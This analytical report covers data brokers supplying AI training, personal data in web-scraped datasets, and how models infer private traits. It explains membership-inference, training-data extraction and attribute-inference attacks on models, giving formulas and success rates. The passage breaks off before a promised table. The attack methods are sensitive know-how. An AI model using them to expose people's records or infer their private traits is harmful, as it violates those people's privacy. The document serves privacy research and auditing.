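Some brokers advertise data expressly for AI training. Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites and use apps, is unusual in publishing figures. In its second-quarter 2025 results, Similarweb (2025) said that nearly 8% of its revenue was related to generative AI and language model training. In May 2026, MediaPost reported that Similarweb had disclosed a "seven-digit LLM data training contract" with a technology company and expected a second in the coming quarters.

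These figures come from the seller. They are strong evidence that somebody paid at least a million dollars for data meant for training, but they don't show what the buyer did with it. PPC Land's *Similarweb posts eighth straight positive cash flow quarter in Q3* (2025) reports that Similarweb's deals with model builders usually start as one-time evaluations. A developer might take a sample, find that it doesn't improve the model and leave it out.

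The registry and the earnings reports also don't establish whether the data is about individuals. MediaPost describes it as aggregated, and a figure such as a shop website's monthly visitor count contains nobody's personal data. Yet Similarweb told California that it had sold consumers' data to a generative AI developer or shared it with one. It may have been referring to a different sale, or it may have answered yes as a precaution.

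Socialgist sells data that is more personal, including WordPress posts. In early 2024, 404 Media's investigation *A WordPress ‘Firehose’ Allows AI Companies to Buy Access* traced posts from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, through a chain of resellers. Automattic sold a live feed of about a million WordPress posts a day. In September 2023, it updated the feed's description page to say the feed was also meant for AI products. Socialgist bought access and offered its customers "clean and compliant data" for training language models. In December 2023, it partnered with another reseller, DataStreamer, whose main customers included companies that train AI.

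404 Media could not find out who ultimately bought the posts or for what purpose. The companies did not answer its questions, and the data was too expensive for the reporters to buy and inspect. Automattic's list of prohibited uses covered crime and government surveillance but did not mention AI training. After the article appeared, Automattic said it was already winding down the feed and that Socialgist's access would end that month.

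Two years later, Socialgist disclosed to California, as the law requires, that it had sold or shared data with at least one generative AI developer in 2025. Based on Socialgist's advertising, the most likely purpose was training, though this is an inference. Automattic was also preparing to send posts directly to OpenAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Bloggers deal with Automattic themselves, so it would not count as a broker of those posts under California's definition.

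### Personal data in scraped web pages

Brokered data can also get into a model without anybody selling it to the developer. People-search sites, which sell reports on named individuals, often attract customers by putting part of a report, such as the person's age, relatives and past addresses, on an open web page. A scraper run by a developer, or by an organisation that supplies developers, can copy that page along with billions of others. Because the broker made no sale, it would probably answer no to California's question about supplying data to AI developers.

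The best-documented example of this kind involves voter lists. Google trained its T5 language model on C4, a dataset of text from about 15 million websites, and described the dataset publicly. *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI like ChatGPT sound smart* (Schaul, Chen and Tiku, *The Washington Post*, 2023) ranked those websites by how much text each had contributed. Two private sites that republished state voter registration records were in the top 100, coloradovoters.info at 40th and flvoters.com at 73rd. Voter records typically include a name and a home address.

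The developer documented that it trained on C4, and anyone can inspect the dataset, so this is firmer evidence than the registry offers about any language model. It is less certain whether the voter records count as brokered data, because California's definition requires a sale and the site gives the records away. The distinction makes little difference to the people listed, who dealt with neither the site nor Acxiom.

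Image datasets can also contain personal data. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 for research on image models, consists of 12.8 billion captioned images from web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had copied. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues examined 0.1% of the dataset and found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, as well as more than 800 résumés and cover letters that they could match to real people. Some résumés gave details of disabilities, background checks and dependants.

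The audit was not designed to measure how much material came from brokers, and many people put their résumés online themselves. It is better evidence of how poorly automatic filters work at this scale. CommonPool's makers had used software to detect and blur faces in the images. Hong and colleagues estimated from the faces it missed in their sample that about 102 million remained visible in the whole dataset.

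## What can a model infer about someone from bought data?

Many of the scores in Acxiom's files are guesses about traits the broker has no record of. A model makes each guess by comparing what the broker knows about the person with the records of other people, some of whom have disclosed the trait.

The accuracy of guesses about a person depends heavily on the trait and the data. Audits have found that data brokers' gender labels are no more accurate than chance, while language models can now pick out personal details from text, photos and calendars.

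### How a model predicts a hidden trait

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how analysts at the American retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who had used its baby shower registry. The analysts looked for shopping habits that set these customers apart, then searched other customers' records for the same habits to find women who were probably pregnant.

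As an invented example, suppose that 2% of customers are pregnant, and that 30% of registry customers buy unscented lotion in a given month, compared with 5% of other customers. Buying the lotion then multiplies the odds of pregnancy by six, from 2:98 to 12:98, a probability of about 11%. If pregnant customers are also five times as likely to buy a certain vitamin, a customer who buys both has odds of 60:98, or 38%. This calculation assumes the two purchases are independent, but a trained model can estimate the joint effect of hundreds of purchases without that assumption.

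In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) writes such a model as a function, P<sub>W</sub>: D<sub>i</sub> → A<sub>i</sub>, where W is the training data, D<sub>i</sub> is what the company knows about person i, and A<sub>i</sub> is the trait it predicts. W must include data from people who disclosed the trait, but person i need not be one of them. Neither Mühlhoff nor Barocas and Nissenbaum give an error rate for Target's score, so the case is better evidence of how the method works than of how accurate it is.

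### Why refusing consent does not stop the prediction

Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way the few people who disclose a trait make it possible to infer that trait in everybody else. In a second article, *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation. Even if only a small percentage of more than two billion users do so, Facebook has a training set of several million people, which it could use to predict the orientation of users who deliberately left the field blank.

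One person's refusal to share data makes almost no difference to such a model. If one of a million customers withdraws from the training data, the estimated link between lotion and pregnancy barely changes. According to Barocas and Nissenbaum, withholding consent also achieves less as the people who do consent become more representative of the whole population.

That resemblance is often imperfect. People who announce their sexual orientation on Facebook may be younger than those who keep it private, or have different tastes. If so, a model trained on the first group will make more mistakes about the second. The company also needs some data about the person it wants to classify, and Target has very little data on a customer who pays cash and has no loyalty card.

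People can make a model's predictions about them less accurate by withholding data, but only if they also withhold ordinary data such as purchases, addresses and locations. Someone who keeps a pregnancy secret but shops as usual still leaves purchase records that a model could use to infer it. Few people can withhold all of this data, since some of it is in public registers and brokers get much of the rest without people knowing.

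### Do group statistics harm anyone in particular?

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premium as a result, but it would do so whether or not that smoker had taken part. They conclude that the study did not breach the smoker's privacy, because it established a general fact. The finding may also persuade the smoker to quit.

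Mühlhoff uses smoking to argue the other side. A correlation between smoking and cancer is knowledge about a population, but an insurer that raises the premium of one smoker, Alice, is betting on a single case. Mühlhoff calls this step from population to individual the "prediction gap". In Mühlhoff's account, a company violates Alice's *predictive privacy* when it uses many other people's data to predict personal information about her, without her knowledge or against her will, and the prediction could lead to unequal treatment. The violation doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct.

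Dwork and Roth are right about the study, but their argument defends only collecting statistics, not applying them to people in secret. The insurer combines the study's general finding with a fact about Alice, that she smokes. If she wrote that on the application form, she knows why she is paying more. If a broker worked it out from her shopping, she probably doesn't know and can't easily dispute it.

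Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy, however, is too broad. Stripe's fraud model scores payments without most shoppers' knowledge and can lead to a declined card, so it would seem to violate predictive privacy, even though it protects most of the people it scores. The 2021 version was somewhat narrower because it covered only predictions that led to decisions affecting somebody's well-being or freedom, but a declined card could meet that test too. Neither version distinguishes harmful predictions from useful ones, a distinction that depends on who makes the decision and what the person stands to lose.

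### Why most flags can be wrong

The rarer a trait is, the more of a model's positive results will be false. Take a million people, 2% of whom have some illness, and a model that catches 80% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 5% of those who don't:

| | Have the illness | Don't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16,000 | 49,000 | 65,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 931,000 | 935,000 |
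| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 16,000 of the 65,000 flags, about 25%, are correct. The broker could still truthfully advertise the model as 94.7% accurate, since it classifies 947,000 people correctly. A model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

This list might be useful to an advertiser, because the people on it are about 12 times as likely to have the illness as people picked at random. But an insurer that charged everyone on it more would be wrong about three people in four. If 20% of the population had the illness, the same model would produce 160,000 correct flags and 40,000 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. An accuracy figure for a broker's segment is therefore of little use without the share of the population that has the trait.

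### Audits of broker segments

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested the labels that data brokers attach to cookies. They found cookies belonging to members of a survey panel, then compared the brokers' labels with what the members had said about themselves. Across three field tests they covered 19 brokers and more than 90 segments. The table gives the average share of people in a segment who really belonged there:

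| Segment | Correct | Expected from random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | about 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | about 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | about 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

Brokers probably weren't worse than chance at recognising men. The chance figures are for the general population, not the panel, so if the panel had more women than men, random labels would also have scored below 50%. For most brokers, the segment of men aged 25–54 covered only ages 25–44, which makes 26.5% too high a benchmark. The interest segments may look more accurate than they are, because anyone who played, watched or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sport.

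Shared devices explain some of the errors. The gender label was right for 51.4% of people in households without children, but for only 37.2% in households with children. Advertising platforms did better than the brokers' data alone. When six platforms chose both the data and the websites for a campaign in early 2016, an average of 59% of the advertisements reached men aged 25–54.

These tests are old, but Neumann told The Record in 2024 that many brokers' profiles had not improved in eight years. Brokers also have a reason to put people in too many segments, since each one is another chance to sell the record. Garcia, a former advertising executive, told the same site about seeing one person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports similar contradictions in the files that four brokers sent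 to researchers who had requested their own data.

Tucker's later research found no correlation between the price of data and its accuracy, according to MIT IDE's *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles*, so buyers can't fix inaccurate data by paying more. Accuracy depends more on who the person is. In five field tests with 15 brokers, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) found that brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and that those profiles were more often accurate. *Measuring Biases in a Data Brokers Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, 2022) found racial differences in Experian's data that persisted after controlling for age, gender and poverty.

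A broker can also attach a good prediction to the wrong person. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) checked links between phones and voter records that the companies LiveRamp and Kochava supplied in 2019–20, by comparing the age bracket and gender in the voter record with the phone user's own survey answers. Age bracket and gender both matched in 21.8% of LiveRamp's links and 23.6% of the pairs Kochava labelled as individual matches.

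About 10% of wrong links would agree by chance if the five age brackets and two genders were equally common. If correct links always agree, the share of correct links, π, in Kochava's pairs satisfies 0.236 = π + 0.1(1 − π), which gives π ≈ 15%. The same calculation gives 13% for LiveRamp, from a sample of only 119 links. Kochava's figure is low partly because it returned almost eight voter records per phone on average, so many pairs had to be wrong even when the right person was among them. Konitzer and Rothschild were both associated with the survey firm that bought the links. Their data is also weak evidence of how these companies perform today.

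### Predicting how a life turns out

Better data doesn't guarantee good predictions. In 2017, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had data on 4,242 American families, covering the children from birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables from interviews, tests and home visits. This data was collected more carefully than the data brokers sell.

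The organisers scored the predictions by the share of variation they explained, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams had only about half the families to train on, and a modern model with millions of records might do better. But a child's grades at 15 depend partly on events after age nine, which earlier data can't contain. A trait a person already has, such as an illness or a religion, is more likely to show up in the data.

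### Guessing traits from text

Older predictive models needed a training set for each trait, but a language model doesn't. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, in which someone puts a person's text into a prompt, asks an already trained model for traits such as age and location, and revises the prompt until the answers improve. This doesn't change the model, which has already learned the links between words and traits from its general training.

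*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) demonstrated this with the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual way of turning at junctions that is common in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. Across eight traits, including income and place of birth, GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. Human readers had labelled the profiles to provide the correct answers, so the test left out traits they couldn't work out. GPT-4 could therefore match a careful reader at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it might not identify 85% of a randomly chosen user's traits.

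More recent tests differ in what counts as a success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives half a point for a roughly right answer, such as a less precise version of the true one. *InferPriv* (2026) gives the model a single outgoing message and up to three guesses, with no list of possible answers. The model has to name the underlying private trait, so if the writer asks for a lift, "needs transport" doesn't count. An 80% score would be much more impressive on this test than on one where the model chose between "male" and "female".

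People find it hard to anticipate what a model could infer from their words. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each. The participants did only a little better than chance, and when they tried to rewrite the texts to hide the trait, they succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective, since the clue usually survives a change of wording. Making the text vaguer worked better. The texts were synthetic, and the researchers chose ones from which a model could infer a trait, so the failure rate for ordinary messages would be different. But the results give another reason to doubt consent, because someone who agrees to share a text may not realise what else it reveals.

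Researchers have paid this problem relatively little attention. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with models leaking their training data or with protecting conversations from direct exposure. Less than 8% dealt with inferring traits, gathering scattered facts about a person, or leaks through AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

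### The PRIVA-SEE study

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on real phones. The researchers built an app called PRIVA-SEE that, like many popular apps, requests access to a user's contacts, calendar, location and photos. On iPhones, it also requests access to reminders. They recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half of the eligible people declined, and 465 completed the study for $15 each.

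The app uploaded at most 5,000 contacts, 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and ten photos. It selected photos that were likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private". Two of Meta's Llama models then analysed the data, one for text and one for images. In a further step, a model picked the five inferences most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. This took less than three minutes on average, after which the participants rated each inference:

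| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

About 31% of the inferences were wrong to some degree. Location was the most common subject (24.7%), followed by activities (17.6%) and finances (17.4%), while 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health.

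Some of these inferences involved little guesswork. The model used calendar entries about taking Concerta, an ADHD drug, to infer that one participant had ADHD. Other inferences relied on group statistics. For example, the model inferred that a participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints from the large number of members living nearby.

Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the errors that participants identified. For instance, the model tended to assume that someone in a wealthy neighbourhood was wealthy. The sample made this mistake more likely, since 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the general population by the researchers' figures. Another 18.7% of the errors involved timing, such as treating a past activity as current. In 11.9%, the model attached a correct fact to the wrong person, as when it attributed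 a husband's fairly high income to his wife.

The 48.8% figure is hard to interpret because the study doesn't measure how often such inferences would be right by chance. Almost a quarter of them were about the user "or someone close to them", and a guess that someone in a person's circle has a medical condition is much more likely to be right than a guess that the person does. Radway and colleagues compare their result with the brokers' 24.4%, but that is the accuracy of assigning cookies to one segment, men aged 25–54, where chance gives roughly the same result. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that language models are twice as accurate as brokers.

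None of PRIVA-SEE's data had passed through a broker either. The study shows what an app with these permissions could infer and then sell, and an SDK inside such an app could have the same access. Radway and colleagues call their accuracy figures lower bounds because large companies have more data and computing power. That is plausible for companies with access to similar data, especially as the Llama models date from 2024 and current models are far more capable. The figures may not be lower bounds for a broker that has only purchases and locations, because even a better model would have no calendar data to use.

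Participants became less comfortable with giving apps access to each of the four kinds of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. The study had no comparison group and didn't check what participants did afterwards. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### What wrong and right inferences do

A wrong label can affect a person's insurance premiums, deprive them of opportunities, or give police false information about them if they are under investigation. They can dispute the label if they find out about it, but may have to reveal more personal information in the process. For example, someone a broker has wrongly labeled as diabetic might need to produce medical records to prove otherwise.

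Correcting errors does not help someone harmed by an accurate inference. The Record describes a Connecticut resident who received advertisements from a cremation service after just finishing chemotherapy. If the company knew or guessed that this person had cancer, a more accurate model would only have made such advertisements more common. Better accuracy reduces the harm from wrong guesses but makes it easier to exploit someone's illness, debts or grief.

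PRIVA-SEE's participants were more comfortable with accurate inferences than with inaccurate ones. They felt somewhat or very comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences, but with 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Many of the accurate inferences were about things they didn't consider private, such as their line of work. When an accurate inference made participants uncomfortable, they said the subject was sensitive or private in 65.3% of their explanations.

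These harms may also fall on different people. In a presentation of their research on profiling and inequality, Neumann and Tucker suggested that accurate profiling is mainly a concern for rich people, and that people on low incomes may have more to fear from errors. This fits their finding that brokers profile better-off people more accurately, but they underestimate the danger of correctly guessing that someone is poor. A lender seeking people desperate enough to accept a bad loan needs to know who is short of money, and Acxiom predicts who has trouble affording food.

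## Can a trained model reveal whose records it learnt from?

A trained model can often reveal whose records it learnt from, but how much it reveals depends on the kind of model. Attacks on models of credit, health and location data have distinguished training records from other records much better than chance. Attacks on *fine-tuned* language models, which are trained further on a small collection of texts, have done the same. These methods rarely show whether a particular document was in a large language model's original training data. None of the attacks described here targeted a model known to be trained on files bought from a broker, so the evidence about brokered data is indirect.

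*Membership inference* tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Training-data extraction* makes the model reproduce part of that data, and *attribute inference* uses the model to fill in a missing fact about a person. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a developer trained a model only on the people in Datamasters' list of Alzheimer's patients, anyone who learnt that a man's record was in the data would also learn his diagnosis. Membership of Acxiom's main file would reveal almost nothing, since the company says the file covers about 95% of American adults.

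### Why some records leave a trace

Removing one record from the training data barely changes a pattern that thousands of others share, but an unusual record matters more because no others affect the model in the same way. If a lender's data contains only one 23-year-old with three business loans and a bankruptcy, much of what the model predicts about such people comes from that customer's record. Researchers use the term *memorisation* for cases where a model retains something specific to a training record, beyond the general pattern.

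A document leaves a stronger trace in a model when it is repeated in the training data, but later training weakens that trace. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran one stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with some documents swapped in. When they inserted scientific papers between one and 32 times, the average effect on the model's predictions grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. For documents inserted early, at most about 21% of the initial effect remained by the end of the stage.

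A model *overfits* when it predicts its training examples much better than new ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, trained a small neural network to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone. It was right for 61% of the patients in its training data but only 46% of new patients. That gap is enough for a crude attack, which guesses that a patient was in the training data whenever the model predicts their procedure correctly.

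Memorisation can also occur without overfitting. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) reports it in models that predict where a phone's owner will go next, although the training showed no sign of overfitting. In data from Shenzhen, memorisation was strongest for people with fixed routines, whose records show the same home and workplace day after day. In more varied data from Japan, the model learnt few common patterns and memorised individual movements instead, so an unusual routine is not reliable protection either.

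### Comparing a model with and without the record

Membership inference usually starts from the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts a record. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gives 50%, the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was among them. But a typical, easily predicted record has a low loss even if it was never in the training data.

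The attacker therefore needs to know what the loss would have been without the record. One way to estimate this is to train *shadow models*, which are imitations of the target model built from similar data, some with the record and some without it. In the likelihood-ratio attack, which Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Where Have You Been?*, adapted to location data, the attacker measures the loss on the record in both groups of shadow models. The attacker then queries the target model and works out which group its result fits better. The score is

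log [ p<sub>IN</sub>(s) / p<sub>OUT</sub>(s) ]

where s is the measurement from the target model, p<sub>IN</sub>(s) is the probability density of that value among shadow models trained with the record, and p<sub>OUT</sub>(s) is its density among those trained without it.

Suppose the loss on Alice's credit record averages 0.4 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. The target model's loss on it is 0.5. If the losses follow a bell curve, that value is about 2.7 times as likely if Alice's record was in the training data as it would be if the record was not. The attacker also has to consider how likely membership was to begin with. If one candidate in 100 is a member, the result raises the probability for Alice from 1% to only 2.7%.

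### Why false positives matter so much

Many papers summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. It averages over the whole ranking, but someone who wants to name members cares only about the top. Researchers therefore also count the members an attack finds when its *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly names, is held at a low level such as 1% or 0.1%.

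The table shows why the level has to be low. There are 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 were in the training data, and in each row the attack finds 10% of the members:

| False-positive rate | Members named | Others named | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The last row is no better than picking names at random. The first row is much better, but any one name on the list is still about as likely to be wrong as right.

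A larger share of the names would be right if members were more common, as with the illness flags described earlier. Researchers often test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. This makes methods easier to compare, but it also makes the attacks look more dangerous than they would be in a search through a whole population.

### Credit, bank and health tables

Some of the closest substitutes for a broker's file are public tables of loans and patients. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, used five such datasets, with between 748 and 5,404 records, to attack TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. A lender using TabPFN would put a table of past borrowers into the model's input along with a new applicant, and the model would predict whether the applicant will repay. The lender is then running the model, not training it, but the borrowers' records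 can leak through the predictions all the same:

| What the attacker can do | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| See the predicted category only | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| See the model's probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| See the category and add records to the table | 0.81 | 29.7% |
| See the probabilities and add records to the table | 0.96 | 75.4% |

On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, the second kind of attacker found 10.9% of members. In the example with 1,000 members among 100,000 candidates, about nine in ten of the people that attacker named would not be members. The attacks in the last two rows are far stronger, but they require someone to insert false records into the lender's data. A data supplier could in principle do that, especially to a buyer that checks as little as Mobilewalla did.

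An audit that reports only the average risk can miss people who are much more exposed than the rest. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) measured the risk for each record in a maternal health dataset over 4,000 draws of the input table. For the most vulnerable records, the attack detected almost perfectly whether they were in the table.

Companies also train generators that produce *synthetic* tables, whose rows resemble real ones but are supposed to describe nobody. The Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, held a competition to attack such generators, which it had trained on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team identified 46% of the records used in training when it had the generator, and 25% when it had only the synthetic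 table. In both cases, 10% of the records not used in training were wrongly flagged, and guessing at that rate would identify 10% of the training records. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate records had been used in training, the stronger attack would flag 460 of them, along with 9,900 that had not been used.

These attacks identify transactions rather than clients. The bank's data has about a million transactions from some 5,300 clients, or nearly 190 each, so a client may have some transactions in the training sample and others outside it. An attacker who only wanted to know whether a client was in the sample would probably do better, by combining the evidence from all of that client's transactions. Linking the bank's other tables, which hold more information about the same clients, did not help the contestants, and the winner's scores fell to 35% and 23%. Shafieinejad and colleagues had expected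 the opposite and have no firm explanation.

### Location traces

Kouam and colleagues measured memorisation in three datasets, including YJMob100K, the Japanese phone data described earlier. They trained each model on 2,000 three-day trajectories. For each trajectory, they collected at least 100 alternatives from people who kept a similar daily rhythm but visited different places, then checked how highly the model ranked the training trajectory among them. Without memorisation, about 10% of training trajectories should rank in the top tenth. With a simple neural network, the share was 88.9% in the Japanese data, 67% in the Shenzhen data and 21.8% in the Shanghai data.

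The Japanese figure probably overstates the risk in a commercial model. The data covers more than 30,000 places, and 2,000 trajectories can't include them all often enough for the model to learn much about each. The model may rank a real trajectory highly partly because most of the places in the alternatives were missing from its training data. It also predicted the next place correctly only about 18% of the time. A company with data from millions of phones would have a better model, and each trajectory would affect it less. Making a model smaller doesn't reliably reduce the risk, though, because the smallest network in the study memorised the most.

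Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, attacked four generators of synthetic trajectories, with full access to each model. The AUC was 0.70 for MoveSim and almost exactly 0.5, the level of chance, for the other three. Those three may still be unsafe, because the attacks used simple scores from a single model, without shadow models for comparison.

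Cai and colleagues attacked models that recommend places to visit. For ten users, they queried a model with 100 random places and noted what it predicted next. The user's most visited place came up in 32.5% of the queries, although it made up only 18.7% of those users' records. These models take a user's ID as part of the input and are meant to give personal recommendations, so some of this is intended. It becomes a leak when someone other than the user makes the query. Cai and colleagues point out that it is also a leak when the company has deleted the location data at the end of its retention period but kept the model.

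### Fine-tuned language models

Membership attacks work much better on a language model's fine-tuning data than on its original training data. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, attribute this to developers usually fine-tuning on far less text and going through it several times.

An attacker can test whether a passage was used to fine-tune a model by comparing that model with a similar one that was not fine-tuned on the text. If only the fine-tuned model gives the passage a high probability, it has probably memorised it, but if both do, the passage is just easy to predict. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports detecting 66.3% of training passages at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. If 1,000 of 100,000 candidate records had been used in training, an attack with those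 rates would correctly flag 663 records and wrongly flag 990.

The test used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and text from Wikipedia, so the figure can't be applied directly to a current chatbot and a file of consumer profiles. But a company that bought such a file to fine-tune a sales assistant would create the same conditions by making repeated passes over a small dataset. Of the ways brokered data can enter a language model, this one seems the most likely to expose individuals.

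### The dispute over large pretrained models

Early attacks on the original training data of large language models seemed to work well, with an AUC of about 0.8. Researchers had tested them by treating texts published before the model's training cut-off as members of the training data and later ones as non-members. This made the test too easy, because a program can identify an article that mentions a recent election as new without using the model. Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that such programs beat the published attacks on several of the standard tests.

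In the same year, Duan and colleagues published *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this paper and others found attacks often barely beat guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. But those attacks were weak and avoided the computation needed to train shadow models, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

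Hayes and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 language models, with up to a billion parameters, on parts of C4, the web dataset in which *The Washington Post* found voter records. Their attacks, each using 128 shadow models, beat guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, and was 0.553 for the largest model. More passes made the attack stronger. For one 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

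Banaei and colleagues removed the problem of mismatched texts by pairing 7,814 documents with others of similar length, source and difficulty, then randomly choosing one from each pair for the training data. They compared their model with the Allen Institute's original, which had the same training data except for the swapped documents. No real attacker would have such a good comparison. For new documents included once, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. A refinement that allowed for random variation within each document raised this to 8.8%. Attacks that used only the target model, as most outsiders would have to, did little better than chance.

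The two experiments largely answer the question for models of this size. A document that appears once in the training data leaves a real trace, but usually one too faint to identify it. Repeated documents are easier to identify. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the attack found 41% of the papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although each figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

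The leading commercial models are much larger, and it is unclear whether their size raises or lowers the risk. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the amount of training data stayed the same, but not consistently when the data grew with the model.

Detection also depends on the kind of document. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, their basic attack found 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. They conclude that short, formulaic texts are easier to identify. An entry on a people-search site, with a name, an age and a list of addresses, fits that description. It may be easier to identify than the average web page, especially if several sites carry the same entry, but nobody in these studies tested one.

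### Making a model repeat its training data

An attacker typically extracts training data by giving a language model the start of a text and letting it continue. If the continuation matches the original word for word, the model has memorised the text. Du and colleagues describe how researchers recovered large amounts of text from GPT-2 by repeatedly querying it with different openings. In other studies they cite, researchers got language models to produce people's full names, addresses and phone numbers.

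A language model can continue the same prompt differently each time, so one failed attempt to extract a text doesn't show that it is safe. Newer tests estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. Hayes and colleagues did this for the 1,000 texts that their membership attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers had no meaningful chance of extracting any of them. Even the most exposed text would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, or roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt. An attacker can therefore sometimes detect that a text was in the training data without being able to recover it in practice.

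That model was small and made one pass through its training data. Extraction is more plausible for text that appears many times, such as an address that dozens of people-search sites have copied from one another. Mireshghallah and Li observe that the text researchers extract from pretraining data is often already public. Looking up such an address on the web would also be quicker. Extraction would matter more if the sites had removed the address at the person's request but the model could still produce it.

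Location models can leak their training data in the same way. Kouam and colleagues gave models the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a person's three-day trajectory and searched for the rest. The more strongly a model had memorised a trajectory, the fewer attempts the search tended to take, though the link was weaker in some datasets. In another test, they started from a person's home and tried to find the workplace. Someone who bought a few hours of a phone's movements from a broker would have the starting data that such an attack needs.

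A model can give a plausible answer about someone without having memorised it. If it correctly names the town where a person works, it may have retained that person's record or inferred the town from where most of the neighbours work.

### Is attribute inference just imputation?

Jayaraman and Evans raised the same doubt about attribute inference. Statisticians have long filled gaps in surveys by *imputation*, estimating a missing answer from the person's other answers and from similar people. An attacker who knows a patient's age, hospital and diagnosis can estimate the patient's ethnicity the same way, without using any model trained on that patient's data. If attacking the model gives no better estimate, being in the training data did not make the patient's ethnicity easier to infer.

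They first compared earlier attacks with imputation on hospital and census records. On three of the four traits they tried, two published attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common value. They then set a harder task, which was to choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 patients in a model's training data. Random choice would be right 28% of the time. The table gives the share that was correct, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had:

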